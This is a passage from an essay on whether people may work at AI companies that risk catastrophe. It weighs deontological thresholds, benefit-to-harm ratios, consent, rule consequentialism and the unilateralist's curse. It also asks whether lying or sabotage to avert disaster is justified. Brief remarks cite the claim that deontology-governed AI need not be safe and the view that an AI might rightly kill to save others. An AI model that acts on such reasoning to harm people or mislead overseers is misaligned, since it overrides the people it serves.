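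Alexander may have given up too soon. He permits the guard's job because other people have already broken the norm. The exception for people who would otherwise lose is narrower, and it doesn't obviously cover the guard, because when he refuses, the prisoners lose and he loses nothing to the other guards. That exception also fits an AI company better than it fits an applicant. A careful company that stops alone may lose the race to reckless rivals, much as Ukraine would lose a war, but a software engineer who works elsewhere loses only a job.

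The guard is a poor comparison for most AI staff because he beats prisoners himself, every day, and the harm is certain. The lead designer at an AI company comes closest to him, but even the designer is risking harm that may never happen. Konrad Morgen is a better comparison for the safety researcher, because he tried to restrain an institution from inside and never beat anybody.

### Does it depend on what she believes?

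One reply to Alexander is that a prohibition of this kind must depend on the worker's own beliefs. Nobody thinks it is forbidden to work for a company that uses AI to help puppies. The prohibition applies only because some companies might cause extreme harm, and deontologists care about what people intend. So a worker violates it only if she thinks her company is likely to do great harm. If she doesn't, critics should tell her she is mistaken about the facts rather than accuse her of breaking a rule she would agree with.

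This is right about honest mistakes. Suppose an engineer has read the arguments carefully, talked to people who disagree with her and concluded that the risk is tiny. She may be wrong, but she is not knowingly helping to endanger anyone.

Lepora and Goodin hold helpers responsible for what they could and should have known, so a worker isn't excused just because she never looked. She has an excuse if she had no way of finding out, or if she had no obligation to spend time finding out. Few AI researchers have that excuse, since the heads of their companies have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. How much a worker should investigate presumably depends on her role. A lead designer can't reasonably leave the question to others, as a cafeteria worker can. Someone who avoids the arguments because she might then have to resign has an especially weak excuse.

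Some defenders of AI staff reply that failing to think hard about one's employer is an ordinary human fault. Critics answer that most people with this fault don't work on something so dangerous. Both may be right, since a common fault can be serious in someone whose work is dangerous, such as a pilot.

People can also be unsure whether their work does harm. One Anthropic employee who works on making its models more capable thinks the work reduces the risk of extinction overall, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake. A rule that applies only to people who believe they are doing harm would not cover this employee, yet a 25% chance of making extinction more likely is a large risk to take on other people's behalf.

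If the rule depended only on whether someone believed the project was dangerous, people conscientious enough to study the danger and take it seriously would have to stay away, while people who had never thought about it could keep working.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took the danger of AI seriously and joined an AI company anyway. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he mostly studied risks from AI, he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He wrote at the time that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to build superintelligence yet.

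He said he went because he thought the work was important and suited him unusually well, and because he wanted to see from inside how a company makes such decisions. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it could study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, share the evidence and push for regulation. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

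But he did not think his decision depended on that judgement. Even if a company does more harm than good, one person's work there may still do good. In footnote 10 he separates two issues, the first of which is about results. Someone who joins an institution should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever it is doing, so joining a harmful one will usually do harm. The good done by her own work can outweigh this harm, but she has to look at the details and correct for her biases.

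The other issue is whether joining is permissible even if the results are good. Carlsmith mentions deontology and a family of decision theories on which people should consider how their choices correlate with those of others who reason similarly. He does not work through either, but he reports a reasonably strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there. If that intuition is reliable, the claim that Anthropic is harmful on balance does not by itself show that nobody should work there.

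The logical point is correct, and the cafeteria worker illustrates it well. The intuition is weaker evidence, because his critics dispute whether it is permissible for safety researchers to work at these companies, and he was relying on his feelings about people he knew and was about to join.

Decision theory may also support Carlsmith's position less than he suggests. He argues elsewhere in the same piece that Anthropic need not stop on its own, because some of its rivals would race ahead whatever it did. But worried researchers do reason alike, so when one of them decides that joining is worthwhile, many others are probably reaching the same conclusion for the same reasons. Carlsmith should therefore ask whether it would be good if they all joined. He does worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care most about safety, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem.

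### His critics

Carlsmith considered whether people who want to restrain AI should work outside the companies, and replied that insiders can also help by publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. So one critic was not quite fair to complain that he had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. But he could have said more about why working inside a company would be the better use of his own talents, since he writes well and already had an audience.

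Other opponents of such jobs think that safety work at AI companies mostly helps the companies build stronger systems. Training models on human feedback, for example, was an important safety technique that also made chatbots much easier to sell. If this is typical, the safety researcher contributes more to the danger than she thinks, and her disapproval of it matters little. Carlsmith published his doubts partly so that nobody would take his new job as an endorsement of everything Anthropic does. That reduces the moral support he gives the company, but Kutz would presumably say that he still takes part in its work, just as Miriam took part despite her pacifism.

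Critics also asked why he would accept shares in Anthropic, which could lose value if he recommended something safe but expensive. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, and to keep reconsidering. It was honest of him to admit the selfish reasons, but as Gardner's arms dealer shows, the more someone stays for the money, the less he can justify staying by pointing to the harm he prevents.

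The most forceful critics think that "don't build a doomsday machine" is as simple a rule as "don't murder". They argue that if several people are planning to murder Bob, it is wrong to join in, even with a method that is slightly less likely to kill him. Defenders of careful AI companies compare them to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critics reply that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and that nobody has asked the public for its consent.

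That is a good objection to the directors and the lead designer, who impose the risk, but a weaker one to someone who only reduces it. A person who takes a bullet out of a revolver before somebody else fires it does not need the victim's permission. The safety researcher can use this defense if her work makes the system safer, but not if it also helps the company release a more dangerous system sooner.

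## How large must the benefit be before a duty gives way?

Most safety researchers make a project less dangerous but also help it advance, so they have to show that the good they do makes up for the harm. Deontologists disagree about how much good that takes, and some think no amount is enough.

### Absolute duties and thresholds

Absolutists hold that a constraint never gives way. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The usual test case is a hidden nuclear bomb that will kill a million people unless somebody tortures an innocent person. An absolutist must refuse, which many people think is enough to refute absolutism. Two philosophers gave answers that are of little use to someone who has to decide. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a truly moral person would not even consider the torture. Bernard Williams thought that such horrors lie beyond morality and that we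 just act when we face them.

In a 1989 article on torture, the legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a threshold deontologist. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) summarises the view before criticising it. Moore thinks it is wrong to torture one innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would have better results. But if the torture would save enough people, he thinks it becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. On this view, averting something horrible counts for more than making people better off, so the directors of the engineer's project would find it hard to reach the threshold just by promising to make everyone rich.

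In the simplest version, the threshold is a fixed level of disaster. In another, it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so the engineer would need a much smaller benefit to justify telling her manager a small lie than to justify wrecking the laboratory. Permissions may have thresholds too. She is normally permitted to quit to spend more time with her children, but perhaps not if she is the only person who can stop a disaster next week.

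Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. Why should torture become permissible at 1,000 lives, and not at 900 or 2,000? Whatever the number is, it also has odd effects. Suppose it is 1,000 and the bomb threatens 999 people. Someone could drag one more person into the danger zone, torture the prisoner, and save all 1,000. (Moore and his critic wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology together, and it includes this puzzle.)

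A sliding threshold may also turn deontology into a kind of consequentialism. If a person may do harm only when the benefit is at least *k* times as large, she is in effect checking that this is not negative:

benefits − *k* × harms she does herself

That is an ordinary cost-benefit calculation with a heavy weight on her own harms.

Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that whether thresholds are ad hoc depends on a more basic issue about deontology. That issue may be how constraints work. If a constraint cancels every reason on the other side, it is hard to see why the thousandth life should matter when the earlier ones didn't. If it is just a very weighty reason, a large enough reason will outweigh it, without a separate threshold. This second view seems better, though it concedes a lot to consequentialists. It leaves the exact number vague, but we can still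 recognise clear cases, just as we can tell a loud party from a quiet one without an exact line between them.

### Ratios of benefit to harm

In its advice for people choosing jobs, 80,000 Hours says it thinks many people would allow someone to do harm when the benefits are 100 times as large as the harm. People with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and people with more deontological views might want over 1,000. The charity calls this its "rough impression of the literature", so the figures are not measurements.

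If the harm is a side effect rather than a means to the benefit, 80,000 Hours thinks a much lower ratio of benefit to harm is enough, perhaps 2 to 5. The ratio can also be lower if the people harmed give their consent. These figures assume that everyone knows how large the harms and benefits are, so a person who is guessing should be considerably more cautious.

The engineer can apply the ratios to her own job. In the starting example for the resignation formula, her work adds 10 in 100,000 to the chance of disaster, or 100,000 expected deaths. If she quit, a successor would add nine-tenths of that risk, so only 10,000 of those expected deaths depend on her. Her objections and safer designs prevent 50,000 expected deaths.

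| What she counts as her harm | Expected deaths she adds | Expected deaths she prevents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything her work contributes | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 |
| Only what a successor would not have done | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 |

With a ratio of 0.5 she fails every test, including the minimal one that benefits should exceed harms. With a ratio of 5 she falls short of 10, but she passes because she doesn't intend any deaths, so the range for side effects applies. The verdict therefore depends on whether she may subtract what her successor would have done.

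Consequentialists subtract it, but deontologists mostly refuse to, for the same reason that Franz could not excuse his torture by pointing to Hans. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine an arms trader much like Gardner's and think that, intuitively, he should refuse to sell to a brutal dictator even if a less scrupulous competitor will. MacAskill's reliance on this intuition is striking because in 2013 he had used replaceability to defend a petrochemical job.

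The engineer might complain that it is unfair to count her harms in full but not her safety work. The 50,000 deaths are only those she prevents beyond what her successor would. If the successor would have prevented another 150,000, she prevents 200,000 altogether, and counting them all would raise her ratio from 0.5 to 2. The two are treated differently because a harm can be hers even if someone else was ready to do it, whereas a benefit that would have come about without her gives her no reason to do harm, just as a surgeon can't justify a dangerous operation by a recovery the patient would have made anyway.

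The 50,000 figure is a guess. If the true figure is 10,000, the more favourable ratio falls from 5:1 to 1:1.

### Which risk does the duty apply to?

These are all expected deaths, and the project will probably kill nobody. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolutists cannot cope with this kind of uncertainty. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolutist thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but nobody can be sure whether the skier is innocent, because he may be setting off the avalanche on purpose.

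The absolutist could forbid the shot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. Applied consistently, that rule would forbid nearly everything, because almost any act has some chance of breaking a constraint. She could instead forbid the shot only when she is certain he is innocent, but then the rule would almost never apply. Or she could set a limit, say a 5% chance of innocence, and forbid the shot only above it.

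A limit creates a problem because small risks add up. If two skiers on two slopes each have an independent 4% chance of being innocent, the absolutist may shoot either one. But if she shoots both, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, which is over the limit, so she may not shoot both. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, makes the same point about criminal courts. The risk of error in each conviction may be acceptably small, but we know that a country that convicts thousands of people will punish some innocent ones.

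The engineer's project has a similar structure. Each of the 1,000 staff adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of disaster, and together they add 10%. If the limit is 5%, or even 1%, the project exceeds it even though each person's share is well below it. She could divide her own work in the same way. If she stays for 1,000 working days, each day adds only about 1 in 10 million. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) objects that, under theories that ignore small probabilities, what people should do depends on how they describe the situation.

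In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that constraints protect individual people, so nobody should add up the risks to different people. Each skier can complain only about his own 4%. This is a good answer for the skiers, but it makes things worse for the engineer, because the small risks on her project come from different workers and fall on the same people. Anyone the project threatens faces the full 10% and has no reason to care how many employees share the work.

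A limit also needs justification. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to provide one using the example of a man who has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If it is at least 50% likely that he promised, painting gives him at least as high a chance as the game of reaching any given level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. So he should paint. If it is less than 50% likely, the game gives him the better chance of an enjoyable afternoon with no broken promise, and the argument for painting no longer works.

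A limit of 50%, however, would let the directors run a 10% risk of killing a billion people. A deontologist could avoid that result by treating the imposition of such a risk as wrong in itself, so that the directors certainly do wrong even if nobody dies. Threshold deontologists can also give killing a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of killing. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what made deontology distinctive.

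A limit based only on probability can't be right. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine someone about to press a button that brings a modest benefit and has a chance of killing one person that is just below the limit. If she learns that the button might instead kill a million people, with exactly the same probability, she should clearly reconsider.

The directors decide whether the project happens, so they have to justify the whole 10%. The engineer has to justify it too if Kutz is right that people are accountable for the plans they join. If she answers only for her own 1 in 10,000, that is still 100,000 expected deaths, far too many to dismiss just because the probability is small.

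### Consent

Asking the billion people whom the engineer's project threatens for their consent would not settle much, although critics of AI companies complain that nobody has asked the public. Some of those people would certainly refuse, and a rule that let any one person veto any risk would also stop planes from flying over cities.

Some deontologists base constraints on a right not to be used as a means without consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a theory condemns pushing a man in front of a trolley, because his body is used to stop it, but allows turning the trolley towards a man on a side track. The engineer's directors do not use the people they endanger, since the project would go better if nobody died. So this right does not protect those people, and they have to object to the danger itself.

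Defenders of the project might say that everyone has reason to accept it because, if it cured enough diseases, it might lower each person's overall chance of dying early, even allowing for the risk of disaster. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this kind of defence with an example from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The residents all face the same odds of being a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance makes each of them safer. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

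That seems too strict if every resident has voted for the ambulance, but much more plausible if the manufacturer starts driving it around the town without asking them. The engineer's directors are in the same position as that manufacturer.

### Would a duty not to risk harm forbid everything?

If it can be wrong to add 1 in 10,000 to a risk, many ordinary activities may be wrong too. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that standard constraints on doing harm would forbid almost everything people do. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. If one of those drivers conceives a child that day, a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child affects other people's lives, and the changes multiply. Some of the people who exist because of the trip will cause fatal car crashes and others will prevent them, so the trip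 may eventually cause and prevent thousands of deaths.

The driver has no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents. But most deontologists think that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them, so the lives saved don't cancel out the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for $1, when one result saves a life and another kills someone. A deontologist should refuse to roll. By the same reasoning, she should do as little as possible. They consider this absurd and conclude that deontologists have to revise some part of their view.

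One reply uses the doctrine of double effect. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits David O'Brien with suggesting that constraints might cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. Constraints would then not forbid a shopping trip that leads to a car crash, because the shopper doesn't intend the crash. But suppose a man driving to rescue five people from the tide can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. He doesn't intend that death either, but most people think he must not run the person over.

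Another reply is that someone can affect whether a harm happens without causing it in the sense that matters morally. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of a schoolteacher who once taught the writer's mother. The writer might never have existed without that teacher, but it would be strange to say that the teacher caused his birth.

The most promising reply, from *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), is that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance. As far as anyone can tell, a trip to buy milk makes no particular person less safe. MacAskill and Mogensen would answer that the ambulance also makes nobody less safe in advance. But the ambulance's designers at least know what kind of killing they are arranging.

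On this reply, the shopper also differs from the engineer, whose work foreseeably makes a disaster more likely. People can object to foreseeable risks without objecting to buying milk, so a commenter in an online argument about jobs at Anthropic was too quick to dismiss a worry about risking deaths as just the paralysis argument. But the engineer's effect on risk also depends on whether she counts what her successor would have done anyway. If the engineer counts all her work, she raises everyone's risk by 10 in 100,000 and lowers it by 5. If she counts only what her successor would not have done, she raises it by 1 and lowers it by 5, so she leaves nobody at greater risk overall.

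MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. Someone who works to prevent human extinction may act despite the harms she can't foresee, because the expected benefit of her work is enormous. But almost everything she does must then serve the long-run future, which they accept is extremely demanding.

### When extinction is at stake

If large numbers can override constraints, then constraints may never hold when extinction is at stake, because the numbers are always large. Greaves and MacAskill have argued that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose a near-best option, provided that no serious constraint forbids it. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* describes this principle as extremely modest, since moderate deontologists allow high stakes to override even the most serious constraints. In *Staking our future*, Mogensen (2019) discusses the related principle that constraints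 tend to be insignificant compared with very high stakes.

Suppose an employee could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million by killing a security guard. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the killing saves 80 lives in expectation, which meets a ratio of 10 but not 100. With Bostrom's cautious figure for future people, it saves 100 million, which is 100,000 times what a ratio of 1,000 requires. Lying to a regulator is much less serious than killing, so an even smaller benefit would justify it.

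People on opposite sides can use the same argument. The engineer might sabotage her project because she thinks it could end the world. Her director might lie to regulators because he thinks a more reckless rival will end it unless he builds the technology first. If each relies on their own estimates, both have passed the threshold, and the duties not to sabotage or lie no longer restrain them. D'Alessandro has a similar worry about machines, arguing that advanced AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe.

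The size of the stakes matters less than it seems for the decision to join. If the disaster would prevent 10¹⁶ lives instead of killing a billion people, the losses that the engineer adds and the losses that she prevents both grow ten-million-fold, so the ratio between them is still 0.5 or 5. High stakes override a constraint when the benefit grows and the wrong stays the same size, as when someone lies or kills one guard. A fixed threshold weakens the argument against joining, because once the stakes pass it, only results matter and she may subtract her successor's share after all.

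An absolutist about killing would protect the guard completely, but would let everyone die if killing him were the only way to save them. Some deontologists prefer to compare people one at a time. The guard would lose his life, while each of the 8 billion others would gain a 1-in-100-million reduction in risk, so his complaint is far stronger than any of theirs. But this method also excuses the engineer, who adds only 1 in 10,000 to each person's risk. Applied strictly, it also makes it hard to explain why saving five people is better than saving one.

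A better answer requires more than a large expected benefit. In the bomb case, a million people will die unless somebody acts, and the torture will save them. But the employee who kills the guard will almost certainly achieve nothing by it. A threshold deontologist can reasonably say that a serious constraint gives way only when disaster is likely, the act would probably prevent it, and nothing milder would work.

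This brings back the problem of small risks, since a thousand people might each have little chance of preventing a disaster alone but a good chance together. The problem seems tolerable, because people who could succeed together can usually talk first and judge the joint plan by its own chance of success. They would also have to persuade one another that the danger is real, which is a useful check on anyone who has come to believe, alone and under stress, that the ordinary rules no longer apply to her.

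## Why do many consequentialists tell people to keep ordinary moral rules?

Consequentialists also worry about people who decide on their own that ordinary rules no longer apply to them. Most consequentialists would tell the engineer not to lie, steal or break promises except in an extreme case, although they think only results matter in the end.

Suppose a consequentialist is reporting to a regulator on a safety test that found a minor fault. If she exaggerates the fault, the regulator will probably delay the release by several months, and she thinks the delay would save thousands of lives in expectation. If she decides only by comparing the expected results of honesty and exaggeration, she will exaggerate.

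### Hare's two levels and Hooker's code

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons why people who calculate the results of every act tend to do badly. They often don't know what the results will be. Finding out may take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They make mistakes, especially when they are biased or in a hurry. And if everyone calculated, nobody could rely on anyone else's promises, though Peter Singer and David Lewis denied that trust would break down. All of these reasons apply fully to the engineer except the second, which hardly matters because with so much at stake she could sensibly spend weeks on the decision.

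The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave ordinary moral rules a place in his theory by separating two levels of moral thinking (*Moral Conflicts*, 1978). At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules they have learned, such as "don't lie". At the critical level, they work out what would have the best results. Hare's "archangel", who has unlimited knowledge and no biases, could think critically all the time, while his "prole" could only follow rules. Real people are somewhere in between, and need to know when to switch between the two levels.

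According to *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare thought people should think critically when their rules conflict, or when a case is so unusual that they doubt the rules fit it. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would have to think critically very often. The engineer's rules already conflict, since she should be honest with the regulator and should also protect people from a danger she helped create. A project that could kill a billion people is also highly unusual. So on Hare's view, she probably has to calculate the consequences instead of relying on her rules.

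Brad Hooker, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, gives rules a larger role. In his version of rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. He suggests a majority of around 90% rather than everyone, because a code for a world in which everybody behaved well would need no rules for dealing with people who don't, such as reckless directors.

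Suppose exaggerating the fault would in fact do slightly more good than telling the truth. Hare would have to call exaggerating the right act, even if a sensible person in her position would have been honest. Hooker would call it wrong, because the best code forbids lying for a slight gain.

Hooker argues that simple rules can be better than rules with many exceptions, because people have to learn a code and then live by it. He is replying to critics who used to say that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism, since the best rule would be "don't lie unless lying would do more good". In his view, a rule with many exceptions is harder to teach, tempts people to think that an exception covers them, and makes it harder for others to trust them. For example, suppose that a simple code would be worth *n* once people accepted it and a more demanding one would be worth *n* + 5.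 If teaching the simple code reduces that value by 1 and teaching the demanding one reduces it by 7, the simple code is better overall, at *n* − 1 against *n* − 2.

Another old objection is that rule consequentialists are incoherent when they choose rules for their results but forbid an act that would have the best results. Hooker answers that a rule consequentialist need not be trying to maximise the good and may just want to act on rules that she can defend impartially. This is a good answer for someone who accepts the theory because it explains familiar moral rules well, but it is much less convincing for someone who accepts it because she thinks only results matter. Many of the people who worry most about catastrophic risk are in the second group.

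Hooker's code also includes a rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. This rule applies only when far more is at stake than usual, so it does not excuse everyday lies, but a billion deaths would certainly qualify. Hare and Hooker disagree about ordinary lies, but both could allow the engineer to lie to prevent a disaster of that size. Her most important question is how far to trust her own judgement that the lie would help.

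### Five reasons not to do harm for the greater good

80,000 Hours gives five reasons for its advice against seriously harmful jobs, and it opposes seriously wrong acts within a job on very similar grounds:

1. The act may violate somebody's rights.
2. It probably has hidden costs. Besides the damage to reputation and character, people who do work that feels harmful every day may burn out, and the skills they learn may be useless if the industry shrinks.
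3. The person is probably wrong about the benefits.
4. She can't be certain that only consequences matter, and people with other moral views will stop cooperating with her.
5. There is often a harmless alternative that is nearly as good.

The charity thinks these reasons probably rule out jobs in weapons development, though it describes its list of jobs to avoid as guesswork. It also rules out fraud to raise money for good causes, covering up misconduct by someone who does important work, and violent protest, even against a potential AI disaster.

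The engineer should take the third reason especially seriously. If she thinks of twenty ways to slow the project and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit, she will probably have overestimated that benefit, even if she is unbiased, because options she overestimates are more likely to rank first. The fifth reason is the most useful in practice. She could report the fault accurately and ask the regulator to commission another test, which would get her some of the delay without the lie.

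### Self-deception

People are biased about themselves, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that human brains are "corrupted hardware". Our ancestors may have gained from sincerely believing that they should take power for everyone's good, and then using it for themselves. If so, someone's sense that seizing power would be altruistic is weak evidence that it would help anyone else.

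Yudkowsky's solution, which sounds absurd at first, is that people who care about their tribe should not cheat their way into power, even when the tribe really would be better off. He words it this way because everybody who cheats thinks it really is beneficial in their case, so a rule against cheating when it only *seems* beneficial would not stop anyone. He still considers this consequentialism, since the rule is justified by the terrible results people get when they reason otherwise.

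Yudkowsky applies it to the man on the footbridge. Someone could answer the philosopher that a human can never be certain that pushing the man will save five people. Yudkowsky regards that answer as a dodge, because people sometimes do face such choices. He thinks a well-designed AI without our biases might be right to push.

The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people judge acts too favorably when they stand to gain from them. This bias gives more reason to distrust the judgment of some people on the project than others. A director who says he must build the technology first, because worse people would misuse it, fits Yudkowsky's description almost exactly. So does an employee who concludes that she can best protect humanity by staying, when she also needs to stay for her shares to vest. The engineer has less to gain from exaggerating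 a fault, although she might enjoy being the person who stopped the release.

### Being someone others can trust

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes a way to build honesty into how consequentialists make decisions. He compares the consequences of his options as usual, but pretends that choosing an option causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to reveal a friend's secret, he takes into account that the friend would probably never have told him had they known this beforehand.

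By this test the engineer should not exaggerate. If regulators knew that worried engineers inflate their findings, they would discount even accurate warnings, and she would lose far more than she gained from one delay.

The obvious reply is that the regulator may never find out. Christiano thinks secrecy helps less than people expect. Suppose that other people have a 5% chance of catching one kind of cheating and a 50% chance of catching another. They see only a tenth as many cases of the well-hidden kind, so each one they do see tells them more about how people behave when they think they are safe. If they react ten times as strongly, the expected cost to the cheat is the same:

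5% × 10 = 50% × 1

They probably won't react exactly ten times as strongly, but most of us do think worse of someone who cheated because he was sure he wouldn't get caught.

Christiano's test allows some lies. He says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. About six years later, he commented that he still broadly endorsed the post, but thought his attempts to justify all such norms by their consequences had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error.

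Toby Ord makes a related case in his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, given after the Bankman-Fried scandal. He suggests thinking of character as a multiplier, mostly between −1 and +1, on everything else a person does. Character can therefore matter a great deal even though nobody is a thousand times as virtuous as anybody else, whereas charities and careers can differ in their impact by a factor of thousands. Someone with a multiplier of −0.2 does harm, and a thousand times as much of it when running a billion-dollar company as when running a million-dollar one. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the directors' character matters more than that of almost anyone else on the project.

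Ord also thinks people should stop short of maximising. If someone can save 1, 99 or 100 lives, the important thing is not to settle for 1. Going from 99 to 100 adds little and may require the acts that a decent person would leave until last. Karnofsky gave a similar warning about maximisation. This is good advice for most careers, but the engineer may not see her choice as a step from 99 to 100, because she thinks the lie could prevent a disaster.

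### The unilateralist's curse

Even honest, unselfish people with good judgement can do harm when any one of them is able to act alone. Suppose that five people on the project have access to its full plans. Each is considering whether to publish them so that outside scientists can look for dangers. Publication would in fact do more harm than good, because reckless rivals would copy the design. Each of the five has a 10% chance of misjudging this, and their errors are independent. If *p* is the chance that one person gets it wrong and *N* is the number of people, the chance that at least one publishes is:

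1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If twenty people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that a harmful act would be beneficial, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will make that mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the person who acts tends to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits of acting. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released some, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

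The same arithmetic applies to building a dangerous technology. If any of five companies could build it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

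The curse also has a reversed form, in which any one person can block something good. If a safe and useful product needs five signatures, and each signatory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the product has a 41% chance of being blocked. The curse is a reason for caution about leaking plans, but it gives little reason to stay in a job, because an ordinary resignation neither releases nor stops anything by itself.

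Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The people involved can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can require a larger apparent benefit before acting, assuming that the others have considered the same choice and declined. In one version of the model, when four people could act, each should do so only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in her estimate. Or they can keep their own opinions but defer to others when they act, by following the law, holding a majority vote, or imagining how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

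A vote makes mistaken publication much less likely if the engineers' errors are independent. At least three of the five would have to be wrong for a majority to favour publication, and the chance of that is about 0.9%, compared with a 41% chance of publication when each decides alone. But colleagues at one company read the same memos, own the same shares and talk to each other, so they may all make the same mistake, which a vote won't correct.

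A vote among the people with access to the plans may also lean towards the project, because those who thought the technology too dangerous may have refused to join and so have neither access nor a vote.

The best-known objection to imagining a vote is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. They also admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses against them. They suggest that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some rashness did them good. This is fair, but the engineer then has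 to judge whether her workplace suffers more from rashness or from silence. In a company where people with doubts rarely speak up, imagining a vote could make them even less likely to do so.

### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Someone who leans towards consequentialism can also keep the rules because she may be wrong about consequentialism. Ord gives the example of killing a million people to save a million and one. This is a gain of one life under utilitarianism but an atrocity under nearly every other theory. Someone 90% sure of utilitarianism would be foolish to do it, because she would risk doing something monstrous for a very small gain.

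One way to make this precise is to weight each theory's verdict by how likely she thinks the theory is to be true. Suppose she gives 70% to a theory on which only results matter and 30% to one on which lying to a regulator is as bad as letting five people die. If the lie would save one life in expectation, its value is:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

So she should tell the truth. But if she expects the lie to save 1,000 lives, the result is 698.5 in favour of lying. The result would still favour lying if she gave the results-only theory only a 1% chance of being right, since 0.01 × 1,000 is 10 and 0.99 × 5 is 4.95. When the stakes are high enough, the theory with the biggest numbers determines the result almost regardless of how likely she thinks it is to be true. With the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate, the other theory has almost no effect on the result.

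Constraints can dominate in the same way. If she gives any credence to an absolute rule against lying, and treats breaking it as infinitely bad, she may never lie, whatever the results. Neither outcome looks like a compromise between theories. Weighing lives against lies is also largely guesswork, because the theories don't supply a common unit.

She could instead let each theory's influence depend only on how plausible she finds it, much as parties in a parliament get seats according to their votes, not how strongly they feel. She might then follow the results-only theory when choosing where to work and how to spend her money, and follow the other theory in not lying. Moral uncertainty therefore gives her a good reason not to lie for a small gain. Whether it also gives her a good reason to keep a constraint when extinction is at stake depends on how the theories should be combined, which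 Ord says is still up for debate.

### When she is sure

The obvious weakness of all these arguments is that the rules seem to stop applying once a person is confident enough. If she should be honest only because she might be mistaken, biased or found out, then she is allowed to lie when she is sure that none of these is the case. *Two-level utilitarianism* reports the related objection that people who see their principles as useful devices will be less committed to them.

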